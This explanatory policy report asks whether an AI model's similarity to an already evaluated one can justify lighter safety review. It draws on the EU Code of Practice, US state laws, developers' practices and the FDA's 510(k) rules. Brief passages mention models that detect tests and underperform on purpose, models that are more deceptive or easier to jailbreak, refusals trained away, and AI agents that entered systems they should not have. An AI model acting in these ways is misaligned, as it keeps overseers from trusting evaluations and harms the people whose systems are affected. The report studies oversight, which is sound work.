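# Could similarity to an already evaluated AI model justify lighter review of a new one?

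## What it would mean to rely on similarity instead of testing

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers and outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities, undesirable behaviour and weak safeguards. These tests take weeks. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing new versions and specialised variants, many of which are closely related to a model that has already been tested. A similarity argument is the claim that a new model is enough like a tested one for a regulator to accept a shorter review, or none.

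Suppose a developer's general-purpose model (the reference model) has passed a full evaluation, meaning the complete set of tests that a regulator or a safety framework would otherwise require. Three months later, the developer trains the same model a little further on legal contracts to sell it to law firms. The developer asks the regulator for a lighter review of this new version (the candidate model), arguing that the model learned nothing about viruses or hacking from the contracts. The request may well be reasonable, but to grant it, the regulator has to accept several separate claims, and the developer's argument supports only part of one of them.

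### What an evaluation covers, and what it costs

An evaluation covers what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists fourteen kinds of capability to consider, including offensive hacking, weapons knowledge and evading human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, including a tendency to deceive and a disregard for the law. Evaluators also test safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, by trying to talk the model out of its refusals (jailbreaking) or to train the refusals away.

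Testing a new model can take a lot of work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for a life-science research model, lists eight tests under biological and chemical risk alone, from questions about laboratory protocols to a screen on how coronaviruses enter cells. It also has separate sections on cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards.

For most risks and methods, the European code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluators to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Evaluators have often had less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build new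 tests or rerun failed ones, and mostly find the obvious problems. Longer periods take more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

OpenAI dated its addendum October 30, 2026. Fifteen business days later, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing another OpenAI safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Short of time, Mowshowitz tried to skip whatever looked as expected, which is an informal similarity argument.

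Even a full evaluation relies on a smaller assumption of similarity. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the 20 days before release, so evaluators may have tested something rather different from what the public gets. Anyone who applies the test results to the released model assumes that the late changes did not matter. The developer of the contract model wants to make the same assumption about a larger change.

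### How a candidate model comes about

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. When a user types a sentence, the computer turns it into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes on the result. These intermediate results are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same until someone alters the model.

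*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's representation at a given layer as a table of activations, with N rows, one for each input, and D columns, one for each activation recorded at that layer. The table records how the model encodes those particular inputs at that layer.

The developer makes the contract model by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on new data. The developer may adjust every weight, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which takes much less computing power. The model can learn from worked examples of good answers, or from rewards based on human judgements, which steer it towards the answers people prefer.

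Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, such as 4 or 8 bits, so that the model takes up less memory. The developer adds no new material, but the rounding can still shift the outputs. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) expect such simplification to make a model worse at its tasks, if anything.

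In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is often smaller and may have a different internal design. It can learn much of the teacher's behavior without containing any of the teacher's weights.

The most distantly related candidates come from new pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model starts with random weights and learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. A developer could reuse an old training method on newer data and get a model with nearly the same test scores as its predecessor, even though the two share no training steps.

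Some changes to a model don't affect its outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a new file format, different chips, and faster algorithms that give identical results. For these changes, the similarity argument is trivially sound with respect to the model itself.

### Three ways for two models to be alike

Behavioural similarity is how close two models' outputs are on the same inputs. An evaluator can measure it with black-box access, which means sending questions and reading answers. The result depends heavily on the questions chosen. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a test set merely because it is easy, and then differ on unfamiliar inputs.

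Representational similarity is how close two models' activations are on the same inputs, according to a stated measure. The measure must be stated because the raw numbers are not directly comparable. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) explains that one network may produce exactly the same activations as another, but with the axes in a different order or the signs reversed. A useful measure has to ignore trivial differences like these and still register the important ones, and researchers disagree about which differences are trivial. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one common choice among dozens.

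A model's lineage is the record of which model it was derived from and what changes were made. A similarity score cannot establish this history. The contract model has a clear lineage, but this does not show what effect the extra training had.

None of the three kinds of similarity can stand in for another. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models' outputs differ clearly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step from representation to answer explains the whole gap. The reverse does not hold, because models can reach the same answers through different representations. Representations that a measure scores as similar can also lead to different answers. They conclude that one cannot in general expect behavioural and representational scores to correlate. A developer who reports that a candidate "is similar" has therefore reported very little without specifying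 the kind of similarity and the measure.

The kinds of similarity an outsider can check depend on their access. Comparing representations requires some access to the model's internals, and full white-box access lets evaluators examine the activations and retrain the model. Checking lineage requires the developer's records. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be suitable when a developer releases a minor update. That seems sensible, but someone first has to establish that the update is minor, and an evaluator with so little access and information can judge that only from the model's outputs.

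### Similar to the reference, or no more capable than it

Developers sometimes claim instead that the candidate is no more capable than the reference, which is easy to confuse with similarity. This claim only sets an upper limit on capability, so a candidate that scores far below the reference on every test satisfies it despite being quite unlike the reference. A very similar candidate can fail it if it gives almost exactly the same answers but is slightly better at one dangerous task.

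For misuse risks, the one-sided claim that the new model is no more capable than the reference is often the more useful of the two, because a regulator who has accepted a model with a certain knowledge of chemistry has little reason to worry about one with less. The European code's provision for lighter treatment is also one-sided, requiring the new model's benchmark scores to be lower than or equal to the reference model's, give or take a negligible error.

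But the one-sided claim covers only capabilities. A weaker model can be more inclined to deceive its users or easier to jailbreak, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system's propensities, and with them its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. Low scores can also mislead. The code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and underperforming on it, and a hurried evaluator can get a low score from a capable model by prompting it badly. The developer of the contract model might therefore be able to rely on the one-sided claim to skip the capability tests, but would need other evidence about the model's propensities and safeguards.

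### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the developer's request rests on four premises.

1. Evaluators tested the reference model properly and found its risks acceptable.
2. The candidate is similar to the reference by some measure S.
3. Similarity by S preserves the properties that made the reference acceptable.
4. The candidate's use, tools and safeguards are the same as those of the reference.

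Therefore a lighter review of the candidate is enough. "Lighter" can mean anything from dropping a few tests to dropping all of them, and the more tests the developer wants to drop, the better supported the premises need to be.

The first premise can be checked against the record, which may show that the reference model's evaluation was inadequate. If the evaluators had one week where they needed four, whatever they missed may also be present in the candidate and in every later model whose review relies on the same result. Evaluations also become outdated. Under the European Commission's code, a material improvement in testing methods can be enough reason for a developer to reopen its risk assessment.

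The fourth premise can fail even when the two models are identical. If the developer changes no weights but connects the reference model to a law firm's email and lets it send messages, the two models will match perfectly in any comparison. The risks still differ, because a model that could only draft a misleading letter can now send it. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify tools, better prompting and the software that organises a model's work as changes to the surrounding system, not to the underlying model. The code nevertheless includes extra tools and more computing power during use among the changes that can call for a new assessment.

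Measuring S, as the second premise requires, is mostly a technical job. An evaluator picks the inputs, runs both models and computes a number.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that similarity by S preserves what made the reference acceptable. This is a general claim about how a measurement relates to risk, so a particular candidate's score cannot confirm it. The direct way to confirm it would be to run the full evaluation on the candidate, which the developer hopes to avoid. The evidence therefore has to come from many earlier pairs of models in which evaluators fully tested both members and could see whether a high S went with unchanged risk. Even then, the regulator must judge whether the new pair resembles the old ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline experiments of roughly this kind. In one, researchers would quantise several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and check whether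 the degree of rounding predicts the change in measured capabilities. For fine-tuning, they know of no technique that can bound the change in behaviour in advance, and they doubt that one will arrive soon.

Another difficulty is that S is usually some sort of average, while the properties that worry a regulator tend to be rare. Suppose the contract model and its reference give the same answer to 9,990 questions out of 10,000, which is 99.9 per cent agreement. With that same score, the developer has a good case if the ten exceptions are scattered over trivia, but no case if all ten are requests for help with a pathogen that the reference refused and the contract model answered.

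The third premise may also hold for one property but not another. Good evidence that quantisation does not add dangerous knowledge would support dropping some capability tests on a quantised copy. The copy would still need the safeguard tests, because that evidence would not show that it refuses what the original refused.

Even if all this goes well and a regulator trusts some measure S, the regulator still has to decide how much similarity is enough, and no fact about the models settles that. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the ancient question of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Requiring zero difference would not make sense, since a model that picks its words partly at random will differ from itself between two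 runs. Any other threshold is a policy choice. A strict one sends nearly every variant back for a month of testing, while a loose one lets through changes that nobody has examined. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a number, partly because they had no data on how many altered models each threshold would catch.

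## Where AI rules and developers already rely on similarity

The European Union already has a written similarity rule for AI models. Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter in the EU code of practice gives lighter treatment to "similarly safe or safer models". The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official text, dated 10 July 2025, and lists its signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

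That chapter applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The experts who chaired the drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and that it would then no longer identify only the most advanced ones. An easier path for weaker models would matter most to the developers of the less advanced models that pass the threshold.

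### Which models can serve as a reference

A developer who wants to use Appendix 2 first needs what the European Commission's code calls a safe reference model. The reference has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) has received the report.
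2. The developer has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and the like.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The early-release option is surprising because the similarity argument assumes that somebody tested the reference model properly, and under this option a release date can replace the test. A model that went on sale in June 2025 qualifies even if nobody examined it for manipulation, for example, provided that nothing else gives cause for concern. That condition tends to be easier to meet when few people have examined the model, because they are less likely to have found any problems.

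According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line with the AI Act. Oddly, this means that similarity to one of these older models can justify lighter review of a new one up to two years before the older model's developer has to show that the older model complies.

The early-release option has some merit, because millions of people had used some of these models by the time the code came out, and serious problems might have surfaced. But the option becomes less useful every month. The drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of mid-2025. A candidate must not be noticeably more capable than its reference model, so no new flagship can rely on one of those, though a cheaper, smaller model still might.

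Under the code, a developer is presumed to have the required insight into its own models. The same presumption applies to another company's model if the developer has all the information needed for the full assessment, including the weights. Downloading a competitor's published weights would not necessarily be enough, because the assessment also draws on facts about training and safeguards that the competitor may have kept private.

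The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. It must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also cover any others that its own analysis identifies. The contract model from the previous section might well count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for manipulation, if practice at drafting one-sided letters had made it more persuasive.

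### When a candidate counts as similarly safe

The candidate must then meet three more conditions, on how people might be harmed, how well the model scores, and what else the developer knows about it.

On harm, the European Commission's code requires that the developer not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for the candidate, meaning a situation in which the risk might become real. This requirement corresponds to the premise that use and tools have stayed the same. Connecting the contract model to a law firm's email, as in the earlier example, could create a new scenario for manipulation, so the argument from similarity should stop there.

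The limit on scores, which allows a negligible margin of error, applies to "light-weight benchmarks" that are relevant to the risk and at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. The glossary defines "state of the art" but not "light-weight" or "negligible", so the outcome depends heavily on which benchmarks the developer picks and how long they are.

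Suppose both models answer 60 per cent of a 200-question test correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 4.9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 10 points either way. The candidate could therefore be nine points stronger even though the scores are equal. With 5,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about two points either way. If a developer read "within a margin of error" as "no statistically significant difference", a shorter test would make the condition easier to meet.

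The code partly addresses this by requiring developers to build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference. On a short test, that should mean the candidate has to score clearly below the reference, not just level with it. But the code gives no figure for the margin, so two developers could apply it quite differently.

The remaining condition, the broadest, is that there is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased. Relevant differences include architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools). No other part of Appendix 2 addresses the possibility that an equally capable model is more deceptive or easier to jailbreak.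 Because the condition refers to known differences, a developer that is unaware of a worrying difference does not have to show that the candidate is as honest as the reference, although the tests it still has to run should reveal some such differences.

Appendix 2 mentions architecture (the model's design) but does not require a developer to measure representational similarity. Elsewhere, the code provides for evaluation teams to see a model's activations where appropriate, but no condition for the lighter treatment involves comparing them. The reference and candidate models do not have to share a lineage, so they could come from separate pretraining runs or even separate companies. The developer also does not have to check whether the two models give the same answers. Two models that each score 60 per cent count as equal under the benchmark condition, even if they get different questions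 right.

The EU rule therefore mostly requires the developer to show that the new model is no more capable than the evaluated one, and to know of nothing else that makes it riskier. This suits weapons risks much better than loss of control, which may depend on propensities that a quick benchmark does not measure.

### What the status removes

Under the European Commission's code, the developer of a model that counts as similarly safe must still run its own state-of-the-art evaluations and meet all the code's requirements for them, including serious attempts to draw out the model's full abilities and enough time to do the work. The main difference is that the developer no longer has to involve outsiders.

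| Duty under the code | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own risk analysis and model evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Yes, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | No, for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No, for the risk in question |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the status covers every identified risk |
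| Published summary of the model report | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | No |
| Published summary of the developer's safety framework | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | No, if all the developer's models have the status |
| Safeguards, security and incident reporting | Yes | Yes |

After an ordinary model is released, outside evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This access lets them test what the model would do if someone removed its refusals. They may also publish their findings, which the developer generally may not delay by more than 30 business days.

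So the developer gathers and judges the evidence of similarity itself, and a favourable judgement exempts it from having anyone else check. Its report to the AI Office must explain how both the reference model and the candidate meet their conditions, but the code does not make the status depend on the Office's approval. The Office may not receive that explanation until after the release, because a developer acting in good faith may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the detailed comparison.

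The code's wording also leaves a gap on published summaries. The waiver of six-monthly reports applies only to a model that is similarly safe for *every* identified risk. The waiver of the public summary doesn't state this condition, although a model can be similarly safe for one risk and not for another. Read literally, the code might therefore let a developer publish no summary for a model that is similarly safe only for biological weapons risk. Interpreting the code according to its purpose, as its text recommends, would rule this out, but a developer reluctant to publish could argue for the literal reading.

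If a reference loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference that the candidate matches or to complete every requirement it had skipped for the candidate. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to take the candidate off the market in the meantime. But the general duty to restrict or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks still applies, so a developer who learned that the candidate shared the danger could not simply wait.

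Declaring two models similar can also create obligations later. The code's definition of a "similar model" includes both safe references and the candidates cleared against them, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a developer to revise its report. For example, if the reference helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the candidate's report may need revising too. This seems fair, since the developer relied on the reference's safety record to justify a lighter review.

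The code also exempts a model from its whole commitment on security, which protects the model's weights from theft, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The comparison is blunter than the earlier one, with no list of risks to go through and no reference assessment to complete.

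### Whether a cleared model can vouch for the next one

A developer might fully assess model A, clear model B by comparison with A, and then want to clear model C by comparison with B. A reference model released after July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", so whether this is allowed depends on whether B's clearance by comparison counts as completing that process.

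There is a case for allowing it. The European Commission's code requires every covered model, including similarly safe ones, to go through this process before release, and the process includes the waiver of outside evaluation. A developer who follows the rules and uses a waiver has arguably done everything required. The AI Office will also have B's report.

The passage on lost references supports the opposite reading. If A loses its reference status, the developer must treat B as an ordinary model, "including completing all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. This suggests that the developer had not already completed those parts for B, so B could not serve as a reference for C. This reading is also safer, because it requires every comparison to be with a model that outsiders had a chance to examine.

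Small differences could add up over several generations. If each new model gains one point on a hacking benchmark and the developer dismisses each gain as minor, the tenth new model will score ten points higher than the original, even though no single comparison found a gain of more than one point. Medical device regulators have long dealt with such chains, in which each device relies on its similarity to an older one.

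A chain would also complicate the six-month rule. If A turns out to be dangerous, the developer has six months to deal with B. The developer might claim that B still counts as a reference during that period, so C's six months begin only when B's end. The requirement that there be no other reasonable grounds for concern about a reference ought to rule out this claim, but the text does not address it directly.

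### New versions and the one-third rule

For the comparison of two models in Appendix 2, the code treats each version separately, but other parts of EU practice count the same versions as a single model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts at its large pretraining run. Anything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission says it takes this broad approach because it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins when developers distil, quantise and merge them. The law firm Orrick concludes in *EU Commission* (2025) that a provider's own later development, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model.

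This affects the contract model more than Appendix 2 does. If the developer made it by fine-tuning one of its own tested models, the two are versions of one model. Under the code, a developer carrying out a full assessment does not have to repeat the parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This rule also relies on similarity, but it is looser than Appendix 2 because it sets no benchmark ceiling, lists no differences to rule out, and lets the developer decide which old results still hold.

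The single lifecycle also brings stricter duties. The developer must keep assessing risk for as long as the model is on the market, and must run quick, often automated, evaluations at trigger points it has chosen and justified in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training. If a deliberate change materially alters what the model can do or tends to do, the developer must finish the full assessment before releasing the new version to the public. Whether that requirement applies depends largely on the word "materially", which the developer has to interpret before it has done the testing that would show how much the model has changed.

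Different rules apply when someone other than the original developer changes the model. Suppose the law firm fine-tunes it on contracts. The guidelines treat the firm as the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

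If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A fine-tuning run of 10²¹ FLOP would use one twenty-thousandth of that. If the firm does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. A firm that cannot determine the training compute of a very large original therefore faces a lower threshold than one that can.

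The guidelines give several reasons for this design. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A relative threshold therefore treats large and small models alike. Training compute is also fairly easy to estimate. Above the one-third threshold, the Commission expects the model to change significantly and considers that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change in systemic risk. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

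A firm that does cross the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety obligations.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the amount of training, not its purpose. A small training run can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and evidence later in this report shows that compute predicts such changes poorly. The guidelines partly allow for this case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission's FAQ is less nuanced, saying that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third, and that most fine-tuning stays outside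 the rules. Few firms that read it will then check whether their small modification changed the systemic risk.

As a result, identical fine-tuning can have different legal consequences depending on who does it. If the original developer makes the contract model, its duty to assess the model's risks continues, but if the law firm makes it, the firm will almost certainly have no duties as the provider of a new model. The original developer is expected to have anticipated such changes, and its safeguards have to withstand attempts to train them away, but it may never see the firm's model. When the firm fine-tunes through the original developer's online service, the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement, in which control over the weights may be an important factor.

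The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise misuse of these provisions. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned.

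The AI Office used the first of these powers quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, recounts that on 24 August the office sent providers formal requests for information, with additional questions about safety obligations for providers whose models carry systemic risk. More than thirty providers received a request. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), one line of inquiry covered the safety of the most advanced models, after a summer in which AI agents had got into systems they should not have entered, and the other covered copyright and transparency.

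On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further and told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that publicly raising a recall in connection with specific incidents was new.

All this attention went to incidents and missing documents, not to whether a developer had stretched the meaning of "similarly safe". The Office could clarify the term. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code provides for guidance on the code's concepts and a review at least every two years. The Office also chairs a joint taskforce of signatories to apply the code consistently. The July 2025 guidelines define who counts as a provider but do not explain what a light-weight benchmark is or how wide a safety margin should be. Developers have had to work out their own procedures.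 METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework for companies following the code, with a section for similarly safe models.

The Office needs staff to check such claims. Its evaluation unit had 36 days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had backed a call for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. A small team would benefit from a rule that reduces the number of full reviews, but it is also less able to notice when a developer has applied the rule badly. The Commission expects to need more detail from companies that have not signed the code, including about changes they make to a model over its lifetime.

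### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that retraining counts towards this total, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting the work into a base model and a series of updates. The main disclosure duties still arise when the developer deploys the model.

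A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The public can therefore read and criticise the test, which Appendix 2 does not guarantee. But a developer can set a lenient test, and the law does not require any particular kind of evidence that a modification is minor.

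New York's RAISE Act, in the form agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025, closely follows California's approach. The earlier bill, which the legislature passed that June, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A distilled model could therefore fall under the law because of the model it came from, even if its own training was far below the general threshold. This connection was a reason for more scrutiny, whereas under the EU rule a connection with an earlier model can only lighten the developer's burden or leave it unchanged, at least until something goes wrong.

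### How developers reuse earlier results

Before any of these laws existed, AI companies were already deciding which models needed full testing. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is an estimate that accounts for better training methods as well as more computing power.

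In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into an explicit comparison. A new model would get a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed comprehensively. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subject areas, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

The baseline is the best feature of this test. Anthropic compared the new model with the last one it had fully assessed, not necessarily its predecessor, so small gains could not add up unnoticed over several releases. The six-month limit guarded against improvements that the automated tests missed. The fourfold figure is harder to defend because it is a round number on a capability scale, and a model could stay well below it and still have become more deceptive.

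When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it reported in an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 system card that the new model met neither criterion for a comprehensive assessment. The company still ran automated evaluations for dangerous capabilities, retested how the model handled harmful requests, and kept the same level of safeguards. The evidence of similarity included a known lineage, a short interval since the last full assessment, modest capability gains and some direct checks of behaviour. Of the developers' examples here, this one comes closest to what a regulator would want, although Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether the model met them.

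Anthropic's policy of February 2026 moved away from the fourfold threshold. The company committed to publishing regular risk reports. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those the latest report covers, it will also discuss what has changed. This approach suits a company that releases models every few weeks. It also makes the company's judgement harder for outsiders to dispute, because the policy now uses the word "significantly" instead of a number, and they would need the data to challenge it.

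Google has relied on the one-sided argument within a single generation of models. In its model cards for smaller Gemini models, it has referred readers to the safety results of the more capable Pro model, reasoning that if the stronger model stays below a dangerous level of capability, the weaker one will too. This is persuasive for capabilities, provided that the smaller model is weaker in each risky field and not just on average. A model built for speed and specialised in code might not meet that condition. The smaller model's safeguards still need separate tests.

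OpenAI offered the least when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It published no system card, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at the company, later added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so at launch the public could not read the safety results for the model Heidecke used as a comparison. GPT-4.1 was also better at programming than GPT-4o, the older model it was meant to improve on, and could take in far longer documents. Under a test like the one in Appendix 2, OpenAI would have had to explain, for each risk, why those gains did not matter, rather than only state that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

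## Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The EU's similarity rule for AI models is too new to have a track record. The United States has applied a comparable rule to medical devices since 1976, long enough for researchers to find out what happened to patients. The rule is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before selling a new device. The FDA clears the device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

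About 98 per cent of devices that need a review before sale go through this procedure, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a lawyer's defence of it. Nearly all the others need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show, usually with clinical data, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

### How FDA decides

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance for manufacturers and its own staff, breaks the decision into a series of questions:

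1. Is there a legally marketed predicate?
2. Does the new device have the same intended use?
3. Does it have the same technology, with no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features? If so, FDA clears it.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, FDA refuses.
5. If they don't, do the manufacturer's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

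FDA illustrates "different questions" with a knee implant that has a new coating, compared with a predicate that has another coating. The chemistry differs, so the technology is not the same, but a reviewer would ask the same questions about either coating, whether the body tolerates it and whether the implant stays fixed. The comparison can therefore continue, and the manufacturer has to supply test data on both points. If the predicate had no coating, FDA might well treat the coated implant as having a new intended use, because it would attach to the bone in a different way.

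FDA interprets "intended use" broadly. A new disease or group of patients counts as a new use only if the change could affect safety or effectiveness and FDA cannot judge the effect by comparison. Only about a tenth of refusals are for a new intended use. This test would suit general-purpose AI models poorly, since people use them for almost anything. If a regulator accepted "answering questions" as the intended use, nearly all chatbots would have the same intended use.

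A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III, the highest of three risk classes, and normally needs premarket approval. A novel device of lower risk can instead take the De Novo route, in which FDA assesses it without a predicate. Later devices can then use it as their predicate. A manufacturer whose application was rejected only for having too little data can collect more and apply again.

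### Predicates that nobody had reviewed

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) explains that before 1976, federal regulation of devices covered little more than misbranding and manufacturing hygiene. Congress then let devices already on sale serve as predicates without any review, much as the EU code admits AI models released before its publication.

Congress intended clearance by comparison as a stopgap for the riskiest devices, those in class III. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) recounts that Congress told FDA in 1990 to schedule their move to full premarket approval. In December 2012, manufacturers could still get 19 types of class III device cleared by comparison. Figures in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* show that FDA cleared 228 class III submissions this way between 2003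 and 2007.

A clearance means only that the FDA considers the new device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. The clearance therefore provides little assurance if nobody ever assessed the predicate.

Even a recalled device can serve as a predicate, unless FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily, so most recalled devices remain eligible. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law left the agency no choice, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The EU code is stricter on this point, since reasonable grounds for concern are enough to disqualify a reference model.

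### Where the comparison works

Another of FDA's examples, a urinary catheter with a built-in thermometer, is the kind of device the procedure handles best. Doctors know both parts well, and neither part changes the risks of the other if the manufacturer has combined them properly. The reviewer therefore only has to check that the manufacturer has done so. A clinical trial would be expensive and would probably reveal very little.

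Requiring too close a match also has drawbacks. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 memorandum, warns that it would delay useful devices and put new manufacturers of an old type of device at a disadvantage, because established manufacturers would have entered the market without the burden of premarket approval.

Most devices cleared by comparison are not recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, puts the probability of any recall within nine years at 12.6 per cent, and of a class I recall, the most serious kind, at 0.9 per cent. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2 per cent of 3,194 cleared devices were recalled, including 11 with class I recalls.

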